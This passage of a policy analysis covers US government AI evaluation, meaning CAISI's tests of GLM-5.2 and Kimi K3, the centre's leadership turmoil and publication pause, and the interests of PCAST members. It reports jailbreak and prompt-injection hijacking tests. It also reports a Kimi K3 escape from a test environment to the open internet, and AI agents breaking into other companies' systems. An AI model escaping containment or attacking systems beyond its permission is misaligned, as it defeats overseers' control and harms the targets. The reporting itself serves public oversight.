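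GLM-5.2 is far behind the other models in hacking and rewriting software. It is level with them in mathematics, partly because the mathematics test has become too easy. Every model scores above 97 percent, so the test no longer measures differences in their ability.

To put models on a single scale, the centre borrows a technique from exam statistics, item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model i has an ability θᵢ and task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

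p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has an even chance of solving it. The centre finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores it has collected, then converts abilities into points, so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, CAISI (2026) gave 800 points to that model and 999 to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, each with a margin of just under 30. A gap of 199 points roughly triples the odds, so Opus 4.6 should succeed about three times in four on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

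A single number for each model makes comparison easy but hides uneven abilities such as GLM-5.2's, so the centre also rates hacking on a separate scale. It judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

The testers also checked whether GLM-5.2 would help a criminal. They sent it 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as evading common defences, both with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with and without the jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks the testers gave it without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

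The last set of tests covered hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or document and an AI agent handling someone's office work follows them. The testers tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind, and none worked on GLM-5.2. The model also resisted attacks tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American models.

### Objections to the results

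Developers rate their own models more favourably than CAISI does. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI responded that the model had scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. A private test can help settle such a dispute because answers to public test questions can end up in a model's training data. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI's put it eight months behind.

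DeepSeek could object that CAISI picked tests on which V4 Pro does badly. CAISI anticipated this and said that it had committed to its set of tests beforehand and had not chosen any based on results. The GLM-5.2 assessment contains no such statement, even though CAISI had by then dropped a test of abstract reasoning and added ExploitBench. ExploitBench is closer to real hacking than most tests, which may justify the change, but CAISI did not explain it. Readers who suspect cherry-picking have only CAISI's word for how it chooses tests.

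A second concern about fairness, that the American models had an advantage because they ran without their outer filters, matters less. GLM-5.2 ran as Z.ai had released it, and an open-weight model has no outer filters unless the person running it adds them. All the models kept their trained refusal behavior, and GLM-5.2 did not refuse the hacking tasks.

There is also some evidence that the centre publishes results even when they make American firms look bad. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models worse on cost. But in May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. Across the seven tests, V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. The centre published this under Trump, though the result was unwelcome for an administration that wants the world to buy American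 AI.

### What a test can and cannot establish

A test like this is good at comparing models under equal conditions. It also establishes a minimum for what a model can do, because if GLM-5.2 builds a working attack during the test, that proves it is able to. The test cannot establish a maximum, because a skilled attacker may spend more money than the testers did or find instructions that suit the model better. For an open-weight model, the safeguard results also show only a minimum for how often it will comply with harmful requests, since people can alter the weights to remove its refusals.

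Tests of another Chinese model, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, showed further limits. The British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's release, and updated it on 12 August. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most dangerous outcome, which is running its own code on the target. The best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

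The testers also had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directs it to and gives it access to the network.

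They added that the simulation is easier than real life. Nobody defends the network, setting off alarms has no consequences for the attacker, and the designers deliberately left a way through. One success in ten is also a very rough measurement, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. An official who reads that the model "can" take over a company network needs to know these limits.

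The tests also measured how well Kimi K3 attacks when told to, not what it does unasked. In August the model escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet, according to a letter by Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. Khanna quotes a researcher who found that the model pursues a goal "by any means necessary". The July assessment had correctly reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attacking systems. But the number of steps a model completes in a simulated network does not show how likely it is to leave its test environment to reach a goal.

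The published scores are least informative to officials in biology. The centre's biology test records whether a model answers a sensitive question and how much relevant detail it gives. It does not check whether the answer is right, so a model that produces detailed nonsense looks as bad as one that gives correct instructions. The test also does not measure uplift, the improvement in people's performance when they have the model's help. Measuring uplift requires comparing volunteers who work with the model to volunteers who work without it, preferably in a laboratory.

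### Two directors gone and a pause in publication

Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became the centre's director in April 2026 and was out of the job four days later. Khanna wrote that many people believe the reason was the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, which is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it.

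Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, took over the same month. He oversaw the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, then resigned in July after about three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reported on 21 July that nobody had given a reason, and the Commerce Department confirmed the departure without giving one. In his letter, Khanna first describes Fall's departure as a resignation but later asks Lutnick why the White House "abruptly ousted" both men. Fall left in the same week that OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

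Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became the centre's acting director while the administration looked for a permanent one, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). On 8 November AP reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and that the head of its parent institute was filling in, so Raman was still running both the centre and NIST at that date.

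Between the two departures, the White House told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put Trump's order on testing into effect, according to unnamed sources. They said that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction, and that the centre would go on evaluating models and working with other agencies. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed it. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, replied only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

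The public lost less than some accounts suggest. NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that companies had not yet released, and much of CAISI's work on American models had never been public. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) instead describes more than 40 published evaluations that served as a shared public baseline.

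The pause was also incomplete. The centre published the GLM-5.2 assessment and the joint report on Kimi K3 in July, weeks after the reported instruction. Both concern Chinese models, so officials may have exempted foreign systems, or the instruction may have been slow to take effect. The two reports also contain information about American models, which the centre uses for comparison. For example, an appendix about GLM-5.2 shows how much better Mythos Preview is than GPT-5.5 at attacking browser software.

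By November the centre seems to have completely stopped publishing evaluations of particular models. It still published guidance on AI incidents that month, so AP's November report that it had stopped publishing its research was slightly too broad.

Representative Khanna wrote to Lutnick on 13 August and requested answers by 1 September. He asked why Burns and Fall had left, why documents about the testing agreements had been removed, and why model assessments had been blocked. He also asked how the department would handle powerful Chinese models while the centre had no permanent director.

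But his main complaint was that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration's AI Action Plan had told the centre to research the subject and publish evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna is right that the subject has disappeared from recent reports, but the June instruction cannot fully explain this, because the centre's 1 May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro already covered only the model's abilities and cost. The centre may have dropped the subject to save staff time, or because officials cared less about it than about hacking.

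### The reporting line to the White House

In October the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported this on 12 October, citing The Information, a technology news site that had spoken to a White House official. Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre six months earlier, according to a senior Commerce official. If so, the White House helped to run the centre from about the month Burns lost his job, and Cairncross was already involved when he helped to stop publication in June.

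AP gave a vaguer account in November, citing two former government officials who said the centre's officials had recently received a request to report informally to an office of the White House. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Informal reporting would make it unclear who is responsible for passing on findings, because the centre still officially belongs to the Commerce Department. If a finding never reached the president, Lutnick, Raman, Kratsios and Cairncross could each blame someone else.

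Critics fear political control, and told AP that findings on anything from cybersecurity to biological weapons could be altered or muted to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was to have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. The events of the spring and summer give critics some reason to worry, since a director's departure within days and a pause in publication could make staff careful about what they write down.

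Others argued that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. This is a sensible aim, because a test result that has to pass through NIST and the Commerce Department before it reaches the White House may arrive late or watered down.

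Cairncross and other officials have pressed Trump for more scrutiny of AI companies, so reporting to him is different from reporting to an ally of the industry. He also helped stop the centre from publishing. Both actions are consistent with taking the risks seriously and wanting to keep the information inside the government.

No one has yet reported that this closeness has brought the centre new money, but the administration may soon need to find some. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that the task force was considering how the government could check companies' safety claims independently. He added that the government would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done their part, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and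 support, which is unusual for a company whose products the centre tests. It would be hard to check five or more developers, each of which may release several models a year, with $10 million.

### Classified testing

Intelligence agencies can test for things that the centre's public reports leave out. A tester with a security clearance can try a model on copies of military software, or compare its output with the known abilities of foreign hackers.

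Little is public about how the government tests AI models. The National Security Agency and the CIA take part in some evaluations, according to the Wall Street Journal, but the models they have tested, the tasks they set and the results are secret.

The Energy Department's role is even less clear. NIST says the testing centre develops and conducts evaluations with the department, as well as with Defense, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, but does not describe what the Energy Department's laboratories contribute. Those laboratories design the country's nuclear weapons, so their scientists can judge whether a model's answer about such a weapon is dangerous or only sounds dangerous. The testing centre cannot easily judge this from public information.

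The centre's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, and NIST notes that evaluators from across the government may take part. The centre also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, in which experts from several agencies give regular feedback on national security risks from AI. People familiar with the matter told the Journal in June that some officials believed Trump's order was giving a new group work that the centre already did. That belief had some basis. The work now appears to be divided, with the centre leading unclassified evaluations and having a role in the framework for testing models before release, and the National Security Agency deciding which models the framework covers.

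### The argument over secrecy

One argument for secrecy is that criminals could copy the testers' methods from a full report. Publishing the tasks would also spoil them, because developers' next models might learn the answers in training, so the centre keeps PortBench private. Companies may also be more willing to lend an unreleased model with its safeguards removed if they know that the government will not publish the results.

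These are good reasons to hide tasks and techniques, but they apply less to scores. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the centre showed that it could publish how often a model answers sensitive biology questions without printing the questions. A foreign intelligence service can learn from a high score which American model is worth stealing, but it will usually know already. Anthropic itself said publicly that Mythos was good at finding security flaws when it limited access to a small group of companies and organisations.

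The case against secrecy is that testers can easily make mistakes, and people outside the government cannot find them. When the centre tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics problems, it used Z.ai's short instructions for formatting answers. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without them. A tester who didn't know about the instructions would have underestimated the model and had no reason to suspect it. Readers know about this problem only because the centre described it in a note.

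Publishing the reports also lets readers compare them. In its own assessment, the centre gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. In the joint report with the British institute a few days later, the same model scored 24 percent on the same test. The difference is small and may come from a change in the set-up, but neither report explains it. The Carnegie Mellon University researchers who created ExploitBench are well placed to ask why the scores differ.

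Secrecy makes it hard to judge how good the centre's work is. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. Transformer takes this as a sign that the British are better at the work. They may well be, since they have about eight times the money. But the American testers may also have found weaknesses and reported them privately, or passed them to the intelligence agencies. A member of Congress deciding whether to increase the centre's budget cannot tell from the published record which explanation is true.

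Defenders of classified testing can argue that other experts inside the government can check the work. A national laboratory could repeat a National Security Agency test, and the TRAINS Taskforce already brings together specialists from different agencies. Such checks would catch many technical errors, but they would protect less against pressure from superiors. All these experts work for the same president, and a scientist who disagreed with the official interpretation of a result could not lawfully give the classified evidence to the press.

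## Science councils, public consultations and outside research bodies

A president needs someone to explain what a score on a hacking test means and what the government might do about it. Formal advice comes from the president's science office, a council of outside members, public consultations and research organisations. It takes longer than a phone call from a chief executive, but it usually leaves a record that other people can check.

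### The science office and the agencies behind it

Congress created the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976 to advise the president on the effects of science and technology at home and abroad. *OSTP’s Misguided Effort to Deregulate AI* (Khosla, Fisher and Randolph, 2025) quotes its mission of providing "accurate, relevant, and timely scientific and technical advice". The founding statute, the National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act, also gives OSTP a role in planning the federal research budget.

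Michael Kratsios is both director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and an assistant to the president. The Senate had to confirm him as director, and he testifies before Congress in that role, as he did in September 2025 about the administration's AI Action Plan. Congress can rarely obtain the confidential advice he gives as assistant to the president, so he can defend the government's policy in public without revealing what he told Trump about the attack on Hugging Face.

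OSTP has no laboratories, and much of its small staff is on loan from other agencies. It learns what the agencies know by bringing their officials together in committees of the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body. In 2016 OSTP and one of these committees wrote the Obama administration's main report on AI, which surveyed the field and recommended closer coordination, according to Khosla and colleagues. This method works well when agencies have expertise to pool. But agencies depend heavily on what companies show them about frontier AI, so a committee may hear one company's account from several departments and mistake it for independent agreement.

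### A council of chief executives

Trump re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) on 23 January 2025. His order, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (Federal Register, 2025), allows up to 24 members. The president chooses the outside members without Senate confirmation. They must have diverse perspectives and expertise, but the order reserves no seats for scientists.

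The council must meet regularly, answer requests from the president or its co-chairs, and seek ideas from universities, companies, national laboratories, states and non-profit groups. Agencies must give it technical information when the co-chairs ask, as far as the law permits. Kratsios and David Sacks, the co-chairs, could therefore ask the Commerce Department's testing centre for results it no longer publishes.

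For more than a year, the council had no publicly known outside members. In February 2026, several members of Congress complained in a letter to Kratsios and Sacks that they could find no recent public record of its membership or progress (Office of Rep. Foushee, 2026). Trump announced 13 appointments on 25 March (White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*, 2026), a few weeks before Mythos alarmed the White House.

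*White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) compares the new list with earlier councils. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 members were university scientists, two were chief executives, and five ran research or technology at their companies. Almost all of the 13 new members are current or former chief executives, and only one works at a university.

| Field | Members appointed in March 2026 | Business interest in AI |
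|---|---|---|
| Internet companies | Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sergey Brin (Google) | Their companies build frontier models |
| Chips and computers | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Dell (Dell) | Their companies sell the hardware that AI runs on |
| Software and cloud computing | Larry Ellison and Safra Catz (Oracle) | Oracle rents computing power to AI developers |
| Venture capital | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz) | His firm invests in AI companies |
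| Energy | Jacob DeWitte (Oklo), Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems) | Data centres are potential customers for their electricity |
| Other business | Fred Ehrsam (Coinbase, neurotechnology), David Friedberg (farming technology) | Less direct |
| University | John Martinis (physics) | Less direct |

Eight of the 13 lead, own or finance companies that build AI models or supply the computing power for them. Huang, for example, held 3.61 percent of Nvidia, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom*. When Nvidia's value neared $6 trillion, his stake was worth more than $200 billion, and a one percent fall in the share price would have reduced its value by over $2 billion.

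The council has technical ability. The National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) notes that Brin, Huang and Su belong to the National Academy of Engineering and that Martinis is a Nobel laureate. Chief executives also know what their companies are about to build, which few professors know. But none of the 13 has made a career in biosecurity or in research on controlling AI systems, and the government now wants the council's advice on both.

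The list also doesn't include anyone from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026. Goldman (2026), in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, pointed out that Elon Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, were absent. The White House promised more appointments, which could fill some of these gaps.

Members also need security clearances to see classified test results. The order lets the co-chairs request these clearances, but a clearance can end when its holder changes jobs. Huang lost his when he resigned from Nvidia in the autumn. He had not regained it by 4 December, 11 days after his reinstatement, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance* (2026).

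### How the council writes a report

The minutes of PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024) show how Biden's council handled one request for advice on AI. Biden's October 2023 order on AI had asked for a report on the use of AI in scientific research. A working group led by the mathematician Terence Tao and the physicist Laura Greene drafted it, and they presented it to the full council at an hour-long meeting on 23 April 2024, almost six months after the request. Members questioned them and voted unanimously to accept the report. After the vote, a member of the public spoke for two minutes.

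The livestreamed discussion still included the kind of doubt that a polished report can leave out. Tao's first example of what AI could do was predicting millions of new, stable materials. Greene later said that nobody in her own field of materials research believed Google DeepMind's discoveries would help identify new materials. A president who heard only Tao's example would not have known about this doubt.

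Commercial interests were present on that council too. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said it was critical to immediately fund a national computing resource for AI researchers. Nvidia sells the chips such a resource needs, although academic scientists on the council also wanted it and the case for it is good.

The council's report on the dangers of AI is at a much earlier stage. The White House has said that the Super Intelligence Force will commission it, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The task force decided this at its first meeting, in October 2026. The report is to evaluate concerns including cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". By early December there seemed to be no public draft, deadline or list of authors.

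Timing could be a problem. The task force's report is due by about 1 February 2027, though the deadline may be extended, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. If the council takes as long as its predecessor did in 2024, it will finish in April. The council should still exist by then, because a further order continued it beyond the two years set by the January 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025).

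### The law on advisory committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 limits how far groups of outsiders can advise the government in private. It covers most groups that a president or agency sets up or uses for advice, unless all their members are federal employees. Each committee needs a charter, and a federal officer must attend its meetings. Its members' viewpoints must be fairly balanced for the work it does, and the appointing authority must guard against undue influence from special interests.

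Meetings are normally open, and the committee has to announce them in advance, keep detailed minutes and let the public see its papers. The Department of Energy's *President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2024), for example, announces a five-hour online meeting. Biden's PCAST gave members of the public two minutes each, and ten minutes in total, to speak at a meeting. It also accepted written comments of up to ten pages at any time.

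Trump's order leaves open whether the act applies to his council. It assigns certain duties to the Energy Department "insofar as" the act may apply. Earlier presidents used similar wording, and their councils met in public anyway.

If the council's task is to assess the dangers of AI, it is hard to call it balanced when eight of its 13 members have large interests in AI. The White House could reply that the council's main task is to keep America ahead in technology, and that industry leaders are a natural choice for that. Courts have rarely enforced the balance requirement, partly because the act does not specify which viewpoints must be represented.

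Advice can also escape the act altogether, or escape its requirement of openness:

- A committee can close all or part of a meeting to discuss classified information, trade secrets or other protected subjects. NIST (2026) announced a partly closed meeting of its own advisory committee for 16 June.
- Subgroups can collect facts and write drafts in private if the full committee then debates the result in public.
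- The act does not cover groups that consist entirely of federal officials.
- It does not cover people who each give their own opinion, so an executive who phones the president needs no charter and leaves no minutes.

The Super Intelligence Force is probably exempt from the act because it is a group of officials, even though two outsiders, Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, take part. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, that outsiders may join such a group's discussions without bringing it under the act, as long as they have no vote or veto. The public therefore has stronger rights to see how PCAST writes its report on AI risk than how the Super Intelligence Force uses it.

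### Conflicts of interest and waivers

Openness lets outsiders notice a biased adviser. Section 208 of the federal criminal code, a conflict-of-interest law, is meant to keep such an adviser out of the decision. It bars officials from taking part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse, minor child or outside employer. An official with a conflict can sell the asset, stay out of the matter or obtain a waiver.

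The law also applies to special government employees, who may work for the government for up to 130 days in any 365 while keeping outside jobs. To grant one of them an ordinary waiver, the appointing official has to find in writing that the financial interest is not substantial enough to affect the integrity of the person's work. The test is easier for members of advisory committees, because the official only has to find that the government's need for the person outweighs the potential conflict. In the White House, the president's lawyers handle these decisions, after consulting the Office of Government Ethics where practicable.

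Sacks served as the administration's AI and crypto "czar" as a special government employee, with one waiver for crypto and another for AI. The ethics office required his venture capital firm to sell some but not all of its AI holdings, according to the Hindustan Times text of the Wall Street Journal's report. The firm still has stakes in many AI start-ups and in Musk's SpaceX, which develops its own frontier models. Some administration officials were uneasy enough to research privately whether he could profit from blocking regulation.

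In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held, directly or through his firm, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The paper also found that his public filings did not give the value of his remaining stakes in AI companies. The waivers described these stakes as too small to matter, but readers could not check this from the filings.

Sacks's spokeswoman told the paper that the accusation was false, that he had followed the ethics rules, and that public service had cost him money. The White House said he had dealt with potential conflicts and that his knowledge was an asset to the country. The claim that he lost money is a reasonable defence to some extent, because a man who cared only about profit could have stayed out of government and kept all his investments. Following the rules is a weaker defence, since the waivers allowed him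 to advise on an industry in which he still had hundreds of investments. An official who hears his advice has reason to seek a second opinion, though none of this shows that the advice is wrong.

It is unclear which rules apply to Sacks now. The Journal reported that he left the post of czar in March 2026, and Particle News' *White House names first 13 to rebooted science council* says that he had finished a 130-day stint. But a senior White House adviser said at the time that Sacks would keep his AI and crypto duties, according to Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*. The order that created PCAST supports the adviser's version because it gives the co-chair's seat to the president's special advisor for AI and crypto. If Sacks is only a member of the council, the easier waiver test could apply to him. If he gives advice as a private citizen, section 208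 does not apply to that advice.

The same issue arises with the other council members. A general exemption lets special government employees on advisory committees discuss policies that affect their employers along with the rest of an industry. The exemption doesn't cover their shares, so a member with large holdings in chip stocks would normally need a waiver to work on a report about AI regulation. These rules would not bind a member who sat on the council as an industry representative, and the order does not specify which status the members have.

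### How the question shapes a public consultation

Anyone can advise the government by answering a request for information, in which an agency publishes a question and a deadline for written answers. The agency can ignore every answer, whereas an agency that proposes a binding rule must respond to significant comments or risk losing in court. Nobody has to make sure that the respondents are a balanced group.

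In February 2025 OSTP asked the public what the administration's AI Action Plan should contain, and it received more than 10,000 responses by the March deadline. Just Security reviewed a selection from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the Business Roundtable (an association of chief executives), the News/Media Alliance, research groups and others.

Trump had already ordered that the plan strengthen American dominance in AI, and many respondents presented their requests as ways to beat China. OpenAI described the right to train models on copyrighted material as a "matter of national security". Anthropic asked for 50 more gigawatts of power for the industry by 2027, warning that developers might otherwise train their models in authoritarian countries. Both proposals may be sound, but they would benefit the companies even without competition from China.

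Some responses also warned about risk. Anthropic wrote that new models were approaching abilities that could help people develop biological or cyber weapons, and it wanted the government to assess such models quickly. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed realistic emergency exercises that would require developers to respond to simulated attacks. Google wanted the government to work with companies to evaluate security threats, but opposed mandatory disclosures that might reveal trade secrets or help attackers get around safeguards.

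Several respondents asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, which it did under a new name. The comments may have contributed to that decision, but an agency does not have to explain which ones persuaded it.

In its next consultation, in autumn 2025, OSTP asked a narrower question about which regulations might hinder the adoption of AI. This is easier to answer for a company that has lost business because of a rule than for a person harmed by an unregulated system, who has no rule to name.

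Many respondents described harms from AI or asked for safeguards instead of naming regulations to repeal. The American Council on Education asked for human oversight and strong privacy protections. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, warned of scams, deepfake pornography and the arrest of innocent people, and proposed a tiered system of rules. A coalition of civil rights groups wrote about discrimination in housing and lending.

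Khosla and colleagues, who work with the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, argue that OSTP abandoned its duty to give objective advice by starting from a deregulatory conclusion. But the responses they describe all favour more protection, so their article is a poor guide to the full range of answers. They also want OSTP to start again with a consultation on the need to update the law for AI, which assumes the opposite conclusion. Governments have good reason to ask which rules do more harm than good, and the answers become misleading only if officials treat them as evidence about the risks of AI.

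### Research for the government

Officials who want a more systematic answer can turn to research organisations. Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences in 1863 to advise the government on request, and it now works with sister academies for engineering and medicine. An agency usually pays for a study, and the academies appoint a committee of volunteers, screen them for conflicts of interest and send the draft report to outside reviewers. A special section of the advisory committee law lets the committee deliberate in private but requires it to publish its members' names and, unless the material is classified, its report.

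This process makes the academies' reports reliable but slow. Biden's October 2023 executive order called for a study of how AI could increase biological risks. By the time the academies published it in March 2025, Trump had revoked the order and several new generations of models had appeared.

Agencies can get faster answers from federally funded research and development centres, which private organisations run under long-term government contracts. RAND operates several for the armed forces and the Department of Homeland Security, and MITRE, which also answered the Action Plan request, operates others. OSTP has its own centre, the Science and Technology Policy Institute, which the Institute for Defense Analyses manages. The centres have access to sensitive information that ordinary contractors cannot see, and in return must avoid conflicts of interest. But the agency that pays for a study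 chooses the question and can often withhold the results.

Think tanks choose their own questions and publish what they like, as long as donors support them. They also train people who later enter government. Jason Matheny founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), worked on technology in the Biden White House and then became head of RAND.

Some experts enter government as fellows. A non-profit organisation selects and pays them, and a congressional office or federal agency provides the job. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress this way since 1973. The arrangement gives a Senate office expertise it could not otherwise afford. It also gives donors some influence over which kinds of expert are available.

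### Who pays for the experts

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Horizon Institute for Public Service selected and placed the fellows.

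Critics told Politico that the programme was drawing lawmakers' attention away from existing harms, such as discrimination, and towards speculative disasters. They also suspected that it served the leading AI companies. Vance and Bannon later had a similar suspicion about the companies' own calls for regulation. Horizon replied that it did not promote a policy agenda, and Open Philanthropy denied directing the fellows' work. The article gave solid evidence of the funding and placements, but much less evidence that any fellow had changed a law.

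The evidence about RAND was stronger. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. It also reported that RAND staff had helped draft Biden's order on AI, including its reporting requirements for large models. RAND defended this as its normal work of sharing research with policymakers. An administration has few places to get technical help with an order, but the public should have known who was funding RAND before Politico reported it.

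In the same month, Politico found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also funding AAAS fellows who worked on AI in Senate offices. The concern that funding compromises the Horizon fellows applies to these fellows too, since their funders would be subject to the laws in question.

A fair assessment of the funding depends on what the funder stands to gain, whether it picks the people or the questions, and whether the public can see the arrangement. Companies have the most obvious interest, because regulation affects their profits. Open Philanthropy has commercial ties too, though it is not a business. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, is married to Anthropic's president. The fellows on both programmes had far less money at stake than Sacks or the members of PCAST.

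Funders can also influence research by choosing which subjects to fund, even if they do not alter the results. If one donor pays for most of the studies of AI and biological weapons, officials will read more about that danger than about others. Industry funding for studies of innovation has a similar effect. Disclosure of funding does not remove this distortion, but it helps officials see which subjects have no funding.

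One sign of RAND's independence is that it published a result its funder, Open Philanthropy, would not have wanted. In January 2024, within a year of receiving the money, RAND published an experiment in which teams planned biological attacks, some with the help of a language model and some with only the internet. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The models of 2023 were much weaker than current ones, so the finding is weak evidence about today's risk.

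Agreement between groups with different funders is also informative. Open Philanthropy paid for the launch of CSET, while the Center for Data Innovation belongs to a think tank that technology companies support. Both proposed a national database of AI incidents in their answers to the Action Plan request. Neither a fear of catastrophe nor a wish to avoid regulation easily explains their agreement. Twenty months later, in November 2026, the Super Intelligence Force was still working on a standard for reporting such incidents.

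## How advice reaches the president

An executive order normally passes through several offices before the president signs it. The office that wants the order writes a draft, and the Office of Management and Budget sends it to the departments for comment. A department can correct factual errors, or warn that the order would conflict with other rules or create work the department has no staff to do. The Justice Department checks that the president has the legal power to act.

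White House staff then write the president a memo on the options and who favours each. The staff secretary, who controls the papers that reach the Oval Office, first shows the memo to senior advisers so they can check how it presents their views. Otherwise, whoever writes the memo could win the argument by describing the other options badly.

If the advisers still disagree, the principals (the heads of the departments and offices involved) meet to debate the issue, sometimes with the president. If one of them claimed that government testing might set American companies back by months, the head of an agency that runs such tests could say how long they take. The president can overrule all of them, but by then he has heard the objections and the replies.

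No law requires a president to work this way, and there are reasons not to. The process takes weeks, and officials who badly want an order may leave out colleagues who would object. A president who takes calls from outsiders can learn what his staff have kept from him.

The chief of staff has to keep both routes to the president open without letting one undermine the other. A successful one is a gatekeeper who helps decide whom the president sees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *President-elect Trump names Susie Wiles as chief of staff* (2024). Chris Whipple, who wrote a book about the job, told the paper that "telling the president what he doesn't want to hear" matters most. Trump disliked gatekeeping in his first term and went through four chiefs of staff. MS NOW's *Susie Wiles, Trump's incoming chief of staff, has withstood his political whims* cites The Atlantic's warning that even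 aides who have talked Trump out of reckless ideas lose their place if they say no too often. An aide in that position has good reason to save her objections for the issues she cares about most.

### The reaction to Mythos

In the spring of 2026, a technical warning prompted the White House to act within days. Officials realised that people could use Anthropic's Mythos model to launch cyberattacks, and they spent several days on round-the-clock calls. A senior official described the model as a "red flashing light", according to a September Wall Street Journal report republished by the Hindustan Times.

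In May, Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House adviser on AI policy, helped broker the agreements that give the government early access to models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow 30 days for review, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026). Other officials were already writing an executive order.

Over the summer, Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials met almost daily to discuss AI risks and possible safeguards. The July attack on Hugging Face made them worry about models that nobody controls. They also looked at how rogue developers or foreign states could damage water and power utilities, a risk that also concerned Vice President JD Vance. Senior health officials sometimes joined the discussions of biological weapons. The White House also held regular calls with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam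 Altman, and with executives at Anthropic, despite the Defense Department's quarrel with Anthropic.

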